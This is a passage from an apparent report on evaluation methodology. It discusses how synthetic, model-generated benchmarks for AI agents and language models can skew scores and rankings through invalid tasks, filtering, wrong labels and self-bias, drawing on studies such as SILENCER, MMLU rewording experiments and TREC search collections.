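The valid requests might not be representative of real ones. Perhaps the generator writes valid Portuguese complaints only when they are simple, and the agents find these easier than real complaints. Suppose X succeeds on 50% of them and Y on 60%, compared with 30% and 55% for real ones. With the real shares restored, X scores 73.0% and Y 71.5%, so X still leads. Correct weights can't fix a scenario whose requests are unrepresentative.

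In this version of the example, X's score before reweighting is about 76.9%, which is 7.9 points too high. The decomposition assigns 5.9 of those points to the mix and 2.0 to the easier requests. Yet reweighting to restore the mix removes only 3.9 points, because it gives more weight to the Portuguese complaints, which are the easier requests. An evaluator who knows the size of the mix error therefore doesn't know how much reweighting will help.

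Filtering can make the remaining requests too easy. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, generated 2,200 questions, ran four models on them and found 147 that all four failed. These questions might be hard, ambiguous or invalid, and the models' failures don't show which, so people reviewed them. A filter that deletes such questions automatically also deletes the hardest valid ones. *AgentSearchBench* runs this risk by dropping every request that all its candidate agents handle badly.

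Filters that use language models also let many invalid items through. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether labels were valid. They unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and 26% of the invalid labels were missed by all 14. Filtering with a language model may therefore remove hard valid requests while keeping invalid ones that count as failures. *MMGist* (2026) calls questions "pseudo-hard" when models fail them because of a defect in the question.

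### Invalid requests in real benchmarks

The invented figure of 79.5% valid requests is realistic. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle customers' emotions, reviewers corrected 101 of 580 generated tasks, so about 83% were acceptable as first written. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, only 45% of candidate tasks passed expert review, though the experts also rejected tasks that seemed contrived.

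Defect rates also vary by domain. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major defects in 13.2% of mathematics tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% of safety tasks. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked, so the true rates may be lower, but false alarms alone probably don't explain the threefold difference between mathematics and safety. Removing the flawed tasks from two programming benchmarks raised average performance by nearly 10% and changed the rankings. People wrote many of these tasks, so generators aren't the only source of uneven quality.

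τ-bench is uneven too. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, adapted it for Japan and found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instruction doesn't specify which of several payment cards the customer wants to use, so the agent has to guess. The telecom tasks, which a program assembles, are always solvable.

The team repaired the invalid tasks and compared results before and after. On six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 28% of the time with the original English versions and 78% with the repaired Japanese ones. The much weaker gpt-oss-20b went from 33% to 11%, so it had scored higher than the stronger model on the original tasks. Six tasks is a very small sample, and the language changed along with the repairs, but invalid tasks should lower the stronger model's score more, as they did Y's in the shop example.

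Yano and colleagues also found a case where dropping trials distorted the scores far more than any of this. When an agent returned an empty message or a malformed tool call, τ-bench's scoring program retried the trial up to three times and then left it out of the average, so some of an agent's failures didn't count against it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, the highest of the 11 models compared. Its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest, when the team counted these trials as failures. Evaluators should therefore decide which requests to drop without looking at how any particular agent did on them.

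### An experiment with reworded exam questions

In the shop's example, the generator is weakest where the agents are weakest. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, tested whether this happens in practice. They studied the common practice of having a language model reword a benchmark's questions to counter *contamination*, which occurs when the model being tested has seen the questions during training. The rewording may introduce new errors.

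They begin with some theory. Let ε be the bias of the original benchmark, meaning a model's expected score minus its true ability. Let Δ be the change in bias due to the rewording, so that the new bias is ε + Δ. Biases can be positive or negative, so Chen and colleagues look at the average of the squared bias:

E[(ε + Δ)²] = E[ε²] + 2Cov(ε, Δ) + 2E[ε]E[Δ] + E[Δ²]

E means the average. The proof expands the square and replaces E[εΔ] with Cov(ε, Δ) + E[ε]E[Δ]. Chen and colleagues call E[ε²] the original term because it was there before any rewording. They call 2Cov(ε, Δ) the related term, which depends on whether the new errors occur in the same places as the old ones, and 2E[ε]E[Δ] + E[Δ²] the independent term.

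An invented example shows why the related term matters. Suppose contamination inflates a model's score by 10 points in law and 2 in biology, so the average squared bias is (100 + 4) / 2 = 52. One rewording lowers only the law score by 8 points, which leaves a bias of 2 in both subjects and reduces the average square to 4. Another lowers only the biology score by 8 points, which leaves biases of 10 and −6 and raises the average square to 68. In both cases the original term is 52 and the independent term is −16, but the related term is −32 for the first rewording and +32 for the second. Chen and colleagues conclude that a new test's errors should ideally offset those of the old one.

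Chen and colleagues define ε for one model with a fixed true ability. This leaves a constant in the formula's covariance term, so the term is zero. The term becomes useful only if the average runs over several subjects or models, as in the example. Squared bias can't show whether an overall score is right, because errors of +10 and −10 in two equally weighted subjects cancel in the overall score but both add to the squared bias.

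The experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Four models from 2024 each reworded the questions without changing the meaning, and the team kept the original answers as labels. Each model then read every reworded question with its original answer, and rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that the answer was correct. A rating below 5 meant the model judged the answer to be wrong.

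From these ratings, the team calculated a *consensus-error rate* for each subject. A question contributes to the rate only if all four models rate its answer below 5. Its contribution is (10 − the rewording model's rating) × (10 − the average of the other three ratings), so a question contributes 81 if all four models give a 1, and 36 if they all give a 4. The rate is the average contribution over all the questions in the subject. It rises when the models agree more often, or more confidently, that the old answer doesn't fit, but it is not a percentage of bad questions.

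The team then compared this rate with each model's accuracy across the subjects, and did the same for a second set of questions, which they had altered with fixed rules instead of a language model. The table gives the Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Model | Questions reworded by the model | Questions altered by fixed rules |
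|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.41 | 0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | −0.38 | 0.16 |

With the reworded questions, subjects in which a model was less accurate tended to have higher consensus-error rates. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that how well a model rewords questions depends on how strong it is in the subject. The correlations are moderate, and squaring them shows that accuracy accounts for about 14% to 22% of the variation in the error rate between subjects.

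### Could the judges or the labels explain it?

The models might be bad judges in hard subjects. The prompt doesn't identify the answer they're rating as the official one, so a model that is weak in the subject may give a correct answer a low rating. A hard subject would then have low accuracy and a high consensus-error rate even if all the rewordings were perfect.

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) provides direct evidence of this. It had a judge assess questions from MATH, a human-written benchmark, and assumed that all of them were sound. The judge still gave harder questions lower marks for correctness, apparently because it wrote longer analyses for them and made more mistakes. Telling the judge which answer is official may not be enough either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignore a reference answer that conflicts with the answer they would give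 themselves. Chen and colleagues' requirement that all four models agree removes many isolated mistakes, but not mistakes that all four make.

MMLU's own errors are another possible cause. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 5,700 of its questions. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology sample. They also found that leading models tend to score lower in subjects with more errors. Good models will reject a wrong original label however the question is worded, so wrong labels will give a subject both low accuracy and a high consensus-error rate.

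The near-zero correlations in the table's last column count against both weak judges and faulty labels as explanations. That column covers questions altered by fixed rules, which shuffle the options, replace their letters with numerals, add an unrelated question, remove answers, or turn each option into a true-or-false statement. The same models judged these questions, which came from the same subjects of the same exam. If weak judges or faulty labels fully explained the negative correlations, the correlations should have been negative here too.

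But the rules also changed the judges' task. They made the exam harder, lowering the four models' accuracy by 15 to 21 points. If that extra difficulty was spread evenly over the subjects, it could have hidden a pattern that was still there. Some of the rules also reduce the effect of ambiguous questions, so MMLU's original errors may have mattered less in this version.

Nine people reviewed 300 of the rule-altered MMLU questions and accepted 99.9% of the answers. Gema and colleagues' estimate implies that about 19 of those questions were faulty before they were altered. The reviewers were therefore probably checking whether the rules had carried the old answers over properly, not whether those answers were correct.

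The best test would be to have the four models rate the answers to the original questions and calculate the same correlations. If these were also around −0.4, the rewording would not be the cause. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their results make it likely that models reword questions worse in their weak subjects, but they don't show how much of the correlation comes from the rewording.

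### When the ranking survives

A ranking reverses only if the errors in the two agents' scores differ by more than the real gap between them, so a large gap makes a reversal less likely. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) concludes that using a leading model to test open-source models remains reliable when the difference in quality is large, even though tests written by a model favour that model.

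If the requests within each scenario are representative, a wrong mix of scenarios can reverse the order of two agents only if each agent is better in at least one scenario, which is probably common. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tested models on generated questions about teaching, diet and caregiving, and found that their relative strengths differed between domains. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that a single overall ranking can mislead for this reason, even when the data has no faults.

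The shop can also calculate the most that a wrong mix could change the gap between X and Y. Dropping the invalid requests moved about 10% of the test's weight from Portuguese complaints to the other scenarios. X does best against Y on refunds, where it leads by 10 points, and worst on Portuguese complaints, where it trails by 25, a difference of 35 points. So the gap can change by at most about 10% of 35, or 3.5 points. The actual change was nearly that large, which was enough to overturn Y's lead of 1.5 points but not a lead of 5.

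The covariance formula also applies to the gap between two agents' scores if aₛ is replaced by the difference between their success rates. A generator that is weak in hard scenarios will therefore distort both agents' scores, but it will distort the gap only if its quality also varies with that difference. Chen and colleagues found a similar relationship between generator quality and accuracy for all four models, so their experiment gives more reason to distrust absolute scores than rankings.

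Image recognition provides an example of both outcomes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found wrong labels on about 6% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Removing these errors left the ranking of 34 models essentially unchanged. But when they scored the models only on the mislabelled images, using corrected labels, the leading model fell to 29th place and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They then increased the share of these images in the test, and ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. All the labels were correct by then, so the change in mix alone reversed the order.

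Rankings also change easily when systems have similar scores. On the virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked, the ten models they compared originally scored between 55% and 60%. After the team removed the faulty questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. However, only about 43 questions remained, and it led the models in fifth place by about one question.

The ranking of agents that turn plain-language questions into database queries changed more. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used set. They corrected 100 examples from the larger collection it came from and tested 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, and one agent rose from seventh to first as its score went from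 62% to 81%. The small sample probably wasn't the main reason the ranking changed, because the ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full collection. People wrote these labels, but a generator that produced as many wrong ones could mislead a buyer just as badly.

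## Experiments that change which model writes the test

Suppose the shop's agent X runs on the same language model that wrote the 500 test messages, while agent Y runs on another company's model. If models do better on tests they wrote themselves, X has an advantage, which researchers call *self-bias*. This error doesn't cancel when the shop subtracts one score from the other, so it can change which agent the shop picks.

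To measure it, they have several models each write a test, and then have every model take every test. The results form a table like this one, with invented scores:

| | Test written by A | Test written by B | Test written by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 54% | 64% |
| Model B | 70% | 56% | 60% |
| Model C | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| Average | 72% | 52% | 62% |

Each model's score on its own test lies on the diagonal. B wrote the hardest test, so its 56% there is lower than its scores on the other two, even though the test favors it. B is 4 points above average on its own test and 2 points below average on each of the others, an advantage of 6 points. The same calculation gives 6 points for A and for C. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) call this figure the *bias factor* in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. In the example it is large enough to put B first on its own test,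 although A beats B on both of the others.

Raw scores can mislead for the same reason in real experiments. In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B write questions that mention a made-up term beside a real one, to see whether models would notice. Both models did better on Llama 2's questions, so Llama 2 seemed to favour itself while GPT-3.5 seemed to put itself at a disadvantage. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that GPT-3.5 may have chosen the terms that most confused it, but Llama 2 may simply have written easier questions.

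### Self-bias measured against a human-made test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, use a human-made test as the point of comparison. They first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. The result, R, is 1 for an average model. Self-bias is then the difference between two such relative scores:

B(M) = R(M on its own test) − R(M on the human-made test)

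If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it is exactly average on the human-made test, its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. The team compared the mathematics tests with MATH and the language-understanding tests with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, a bias of 0.103 amounts to about 6 percentage points.

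Some models did relatively badly on most of the generated tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which had probably raised these models' scores on the human-made test. Because the formula subtracts those scores, the figures for individual models are unreliable. Contamination can't affect the two averages, however, because the seven models also served as the reference group. Their relative scores therefore average exactly 1 on any test, including the human-made one. The average self-bias is thus the models' average relative score on their own tests, minus 1, regardless of how much of MATH or MMLU-Pro they had seen.

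### Wrong labels, subjects and style

A model might score well on its own test because it mislabelled some questions and makes the same mistakes when it answers them. The questions might also cover subjects the model is good at, or be written in a style it interprets more accurately. Yuan and colleagues tested these explanations separately by having the model supply only one part of the test at a time.

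| What the model supplies | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The questions, which another model rewords and labels | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| A rewording of human-written questions with human labels | 0.021 | 0.006 |

They calculate that wrong labels account for 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum is about 0.14, a third more than the self-bias of the complete test, so the effects overlap and the percentages are rough. Still, wrong labels contribute several times as much as either of the other two factors.

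An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A model writes 100 questions, labels 12 of them wrongly, and then takes the test itself. Its answers match the labels on 85 of the 88 correctly labelled questions and on nine of the 12 mislabelled ones, so it scores 94%. It answers the other three mislabelled questions correctly but gets no credit for them, so only 88 of its answers are actually correct. A better model correctly answers 87 of the 88 correctly labelled questions and 11 of the 12 mislabelled ones, for a total of 98. It scores 88%, because those 11 answers are marked wrong and its one mistake on the mislabelled questions happens to match the label. The better model therefore scores 6 points lower despite giving 10 more correct answers.

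For the middle row of the table, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and labelled the questions that the models had written. Yuan and colleagues wanted people to do this, but it would have taken too much labour. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini shares some of their mistakes, the figure for subjects includes a little wrong-label bias. The figure for labels doesn't depend on o3-mini, because MATH and MMLU-Pro already have human labels.

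If wrong labels cause most of the bias, evaluators should be able to remove much of it by running the task to obtain the label. When a programming problem has a working test suite, an agent gains nothing by repeating the author's mistake. But running the task isn't always enough for the shop. Suppose the generator misreads the refund policy and writes a script that refunds the kettle to a gift card. The script runs without errors and produces a definite end state, but the label is still wrong, and an agent on the same model may misread the policy in the same way. The run has to show that the result is both possible and right.

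### Combining tests from several generators

SILENCER is also the name of a remedy, which takes four steps.

1. Each model lists the ways in which questions could vary, such as topic, with possible values for each. Every model then sees all the lists, merges the best entries into a list of its own, and writes questions from that. This should widen its choice of subjects.
2. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning, so that no test has a single style.
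3. All the models answer every question. The author of the question compares their answers and reasoning with its own label and decides whether to change it.
4. An algorithm combines the tests into one and decides how many questions to take from each.

The algorithm in the last step begins with equal shares and calculates every model's average score on the combined test. It then correlates the scores on each test with these averages. A test with a correlation of 0.9 gets three times as many questions in the next round as one with a correlation of 0.3, and a test with a negative correlation gets almost none. The algorithm repeats this until the shares stop changing. The idea is that scores on a test with strong self-bias will correlate less with scores on the other tests.

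In mathematics, the remedy had these effects:

| | Average self-bias | Correlation with scores on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Equal shares of every test | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Shares set by the algorithm | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and token use rose by about 30%.

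Most of the improvement in the table comes from combining the tests. Some of the fall in self-bias is dilution, because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can gain an advantage only on that seventh. The higher correlation is therefore better evidence that the combined test is more accurate. Revising the labels helped less than the size of the wrong-label effect would suggest. On its own, it lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111. Models evidently keep many of their mistakes even after seeing six other answers. By o3-mini's count, the full remedy raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini's labels got slightly worse.

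The algorithm gives more weight to tests that agree with the majority, so it can't correct an error that most of the generators share. In these experiments it still did slightly better than equal shares, where each model writes the same number of messages. A team could get most of the benefit by using equal shares, which left a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

### When the generator also judges

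When requests have no fixed label, the judge is sometimes the same model that wrote them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, by a team from Google and ETH Zurich, separates the effects of the two roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. In one version of the experiment, an independent metric scored the translations, and in another, the model that had written the texts did.

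The team turned the scores for each text into ranks and defined self-bias as

bias(M) = M's average rank on its own benchmark − M's average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that a model favours itself. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, with each model both writing and judging:

| | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
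|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's bias is 1.12 minus the average of 1.56 and 1.78, or −0.55. Gemini's is −0.26 and GPT-4.1's is −0.29. Every model ranks first on the benchmark it wrote, so a buyer who trusted any one of these benchmarks would choose the model that wrote it. But each benchmark also compares the two models that didn't write it, and these three comparisons fit a single order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third.

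When the independent metric did the scoring, the self-bias due to the test texts alone was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. A bias of −0.24 means GPT-4.1 gained roughly one place for every four texts. The effects of writing and judging don't simply add up, since GPT-4.1 had a larger bias when it only judged translations of human-written texts (−0.44) than when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

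The instructions to the generator account for some of the advantage. The models originally wrote a reference translation along with each text, and they seem to have avoided texts they couldn't translate. When Gemini wrote texts in Bemba without references, the translations had an average error score of 8.5, compared with 2.7 when it wrote both. A generator that must write both a customer's request and the right response may likewise avoid requests it can't handle. Self-bias remained, though, when the models wrote only the texts (−0.76 for Claude in Bemba).

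### Languages that the generator writes poorly

The size of the bias depended heavily on the language of the test texts. With texts in Bemba or Aymara, most of the biases were between −0.2 and −0.6. When the same models wrote English texts for translation into those two languages, no bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction.

All three models used a narrower vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers do, and each model's vocabulary was narrow in a different way. The same four-word sequences kept recurring in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, and each of these two models translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Claude's texts had none of this repetition, and Claude had the smallest bias from test texts alone, so its large bias in the table must come mainly from judging.

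When the team repeated the experiment with open-ended chat requests, self-bias in English and Korean was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so the team's description of self-bias in English and Korean as close to zero doesn't fit GPT-4.1. Part of GPT-4.1's bias may be leniency rather than favouritism, because in English its benchmark also gave the other two models better ranks than they got elsewhere, by an average of 0.11. All three models can rank better at once only if the judge declares more ties, since tied models both get the better rank.

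To reduce self-bias, the team tried *diversity filtering*. They measured how much each text overlapped with the five most similar texts by the same model, and kept the 50 texts out of 200 with the least overlap. These are the biases from the test texts alone, for Bemba and Aymara:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive texts | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
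| 50 random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least repetitive texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is evidence that repetitive texts contribute to self-bias. But an unfiltered test would look something like the middle row, and filtering removed only about a fifth of that row's bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Filtering required generating four times as many texts as the test needed. Like removing near-copies, it also hides which requests customers make often.

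Portuguese is much better represented in training data than Bemba, so the shop's Portuguese complaints probably show the generating model's habits less strongly. The risk of bias is greater in any scenario where the generator relies on a few stock phrases, because an agent built on the same model may handle those phrases better than a customer's own words.

### Peer rankings as a substitute for the truth

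The rank-based definition treats the other models' rankings as correct, which exaggerates self-bias somewhat because those rankings contain self-bias too. Suppose three models are equally good, so each should have an average rank of 2, and each one's benchmark lifts its author to 1.8. The other two models then drop to 2.1. The formula subtracts 2.1 from 1.8 and gives a bias of −0.3, although the benchmark improved its author's rank by only 0.2. With seven models instead of three, the formula would overstate the effect by a sixth instead of a half.

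Peers can also agree on something false. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged one another's answers to questions with known correct answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the peers' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores that models gave themselves. On a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation for peers was 0.87. So peers are much better judges of a model than the model itself. However, both sets of questions are public and several years old, and many of the answers may be in the models' training data. Peers might do worse on new requests.

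In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models write questions, answer them and judge one another's answers, then compared the resulting rankings with those of established benchmarks. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. In programming, three OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average of 79.9 points out of 100 and other answers 70.9. The OpenAI answers may have deserved part of that difference, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. But if half of a model's peers come from the same company as the model, their average score is hardly independent. The shop should also check whether either agent runs on a model closely related to the generator. Search researchers face the same question about systems that share a family with the model that generated their queries.

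### A study that found little self-bias

Maheshwari and colleagues compared synthetic tests directly with real data, using six models and six datasets. Two of the datasets test *intent classification*, in which a model recognises what a user wants, such as a flight time or a fare. The shop's agents start with a similar task for every message. Two other datasets involve rating how similar two sentences are, and the last two involve *named entity recognition*, which means finding names in a text and identifying what kind of thing each one refers to.

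They measured the error in the scores as an average squared difference. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points. These are the results for four of the datasets, with GPT-4o as the generator:

| Dataset | Typical error in a score | Spearman correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 7 intents | under 7 points | 0.94 |
| ATIS, flight enquiries with 17 intents | about 33 points | 0.94 |
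| Names in literary texts, partial matches allowed | about 10 points | 0.60 |
| Names in political texts, partial matches allowed | about 10 points | 0.49 |

With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The synthetic flight enquiries therefore ranked the models almost perfectly even though the scores were very inaccurate, while the names produced fairly accurate scores but a poor ranking. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that synthetic data works better for simple tasks than for complex ones, which fits the rankings but not the scores.

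The paper also reports that smaller models favour their own tests and larger ones don't, but its figures hardly support this. The average bias factor, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of scores, was 0.033 for GPT-4o and 0.020 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The published average for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is actually the sum of its six results. The mean is about −0.016, compared with −0.035 for the smaller Llama 3 8B. The smaller model had the larger bias only in the Mixtral family, at 0.062 against 0.016, and most of that came from a single dataset of tweets. The average for all six models is about 0.013, or just over one percentage point.

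This is far less than the roughly 6 points that Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics. The most likely reason is that a model seldom mistakes a request for a fare for a request for a flight time, so it has few wrong labels to repeat, whereas it can easily get difficult mathematics problems wrong. Chen and colleagues' experiment with reworded exam questions is consistent with this, since models seemed to make more errors in subjects where they were weak. Maheshwari and colleagues also gave their generators at least one real example of every intent to imitate, which would have limited each model's freedom to choose its own subjects and style, while Yuan and colleagues started from descriptions of the task.

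The translation results look more dramatic than either, partly because they are ranks. If two translations are almost equally good, a tiny advantage moves one up a place.

### Newer models and agent tasks

If labeling and judging cause most self-bias, a test should show little of it when the model that writes the questions does neither. Margalit and colleagues ran such a test in January 2026. Each of their 12 models wrote 35 questions and answered all 420, and only the other 11 models scored its answers. On average, models scored 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

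The differences for individual models were larger than the average of 0.039. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions than on other models' questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. These differences aren't adjusted for difficulty, so Grok may just have written hard questions. Difficulty cancels out in the average, because a hard test lowers its author's difference and raises the other models' differences. In the table of models A, B and C, the raw differences between own and other tests are 21, −9 and 6 points, and they average to the correct answer, 6.

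The way an evaluator selects questions can turn a model's advantage on its own test into a handicap. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote passages with a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. Each time a model found the flaw in its own passage, it had to write a harder version, until it failed or ran out of attempts. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator doesn't systematically favour any family. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score on GPT-4o's final test, but it beat GPT-4o by only three questions out of 700.

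The published scores also cover the first versions of the passages, before the hardening. On those, all four generators had a positive bias factor, averaging 1.6 percentage points. On the final versions, three of the four had a negative factor, and the average was −0.5 points. So the models had a small advantage on passages they wrote, and the hardening then removed many of the passages they could handle. A shop that makes its test harder by deleting every message that agent X gets right would put X at a disadvantage in the same way.

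*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with agents. Eight models each wrote six hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a small computer system and find a secret text. Each model then attempted all 48 exercises three times, and a program scored each attempt from 0 to 10. The team had checked that the scoring worked by running a reference solution, and people reviewed every exercise, so wrong labels should be rare.

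Guo and colleagues published the average score on each model's exercises both with and without that model's own results, although they didn't set out to measure self-bias. These averages are enough to calculate how each model did on its own exercises. The table shows how far each model was above or below the average of all eight.

| Model | On its own exercises | On the others' exercises | Bias factor |
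|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +1.9 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.8 | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.3 |

The average bias factor is about 0.75 points out of 10, but nearly three quarters of it comes from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model wrote only six exercises, so completely solving one more of its own exercises raises its average on them by 1.7 points. The bias factors of these two models are each equivalent to solving little more than one extra exercise. The results are compatible with either no self-bias or a moderate amount of it.

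The same scores show a weakness in the definition of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues use. By that definition, the average self-bias here is about 0.17, more than they found in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Terra contributes to this average even though it leads by 1.9 points both on its own exercises and on the others. Its exercises were the hardest, with an average score of 3.5, while the others averaged 6.2. The definition divides the lead by the average score, so the same lead looks bigger on harder exercises. Some of the self-bias in mathematics may have arisen this way, if the best models there also wrote the hardest tests. This objection does not apply to the experiment with labels, because every model answered the same human-written questions.

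The team discarded every exercise that an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Flash could solve completely, which probably lowered the current version's scores. The exercises consist of written instructions, with no user for the agent to talk to, so they can't show whether an agent does better with a simulated customer that runs on the same model as the agent.

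## Search evaluation: synthetic queries compared with human ones

Search research offers the cleanest comparison of synthetic and human requests. Testing a search system doesn't require simulating a conversation, so researchers can run dozens of systems on both kinds of query and have the same people label the results. Any difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the queries or from chance.

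In a test collection, a relevance mark records how well one document answers one query. Nobody can mark millions of documents for every query, so assessors use *pooling*. They mark only the documents that some system ranked near the top, and the scoring program usually counts all the others as irrelevant.

The usual score is again NDCG, here for the first ten results (NDCG@10). It adds up the relevance grades of those results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. If the only relevant document comes second, the score is 0.63.

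### Human, GPT-4 and T5 queries in one test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs yearly search competitions called TREC. In the 2023 Deep Learning track, five teams searched a collection of 138 million passages and submitted 35 runs, each containing one system's results for every query. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), by the organisers Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, describes how they mixed human and synthetic queries.

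The human queries came from users of the search engine Bing. To make the synthetic ones, the organisers drew 1,000 passages at random and used GPT-4 to remove those that made no sense on their own. GPT-4 then wrote one query for each remaining passage, and T5, a much smaller and older model, wrote 100. The organisers then picked T5 queries that matched a sample of human ones in length and in how many words they shared with the passage.

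NIST's assessors rejected any query that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant results.

| | Human | GPT-4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries kept | 51 of 147 | 18 of 49 | 13 of 48 |
| Average length in words | 5.8 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Passages per query with a mark above 0 | 120 | 78 | 72 |

The assessors rejected human queries about as often as GPT-4's, so a rejection usually didn't mean that a model had written badly. The comparison covers only queries that experts had approved, whereas no expert has checked the household-goods shop's 500 messages.

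Rahmani and colleagues compared 31 of these systems and found a tau of 0.815 between the rankings from human and synthetic queries, with 43 pairs reversed. Craswell and colleagues report 0.849 for the same queries because they included four more systems. All four finished among the bottom seven and were easy to tell apart from the rest. They added 130 pairs but only two reversals, so tau rose although the queries were no better. Many of the other systems were variants of one another, and two had identical scores.

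Rahmani and colleagues concluded that every type of system scores higher on synthetic test collections, whereas Craswell and colleagues found T5's queries harder than human ones for every type. The results probably differ because of the relevance marks. The organisers used the assessors' marks, but Rahmani and colleagues also built a version in which GPT-4 marked the passages, and GPT-4 marks generously. The inflated scores did little harm to the ranking, since that version kept the order of the systems slightly better, with a tau of 0.857.

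### Do GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems?

Some of the search systems use GPT models, so they might do better on queries that GPT-4 wrote. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues found "little to no bias" of this kind. A year later, largely the same team reanalysed the data in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* and reported that both GPT-4's queries and its marks consistently favour GPT-based systems.

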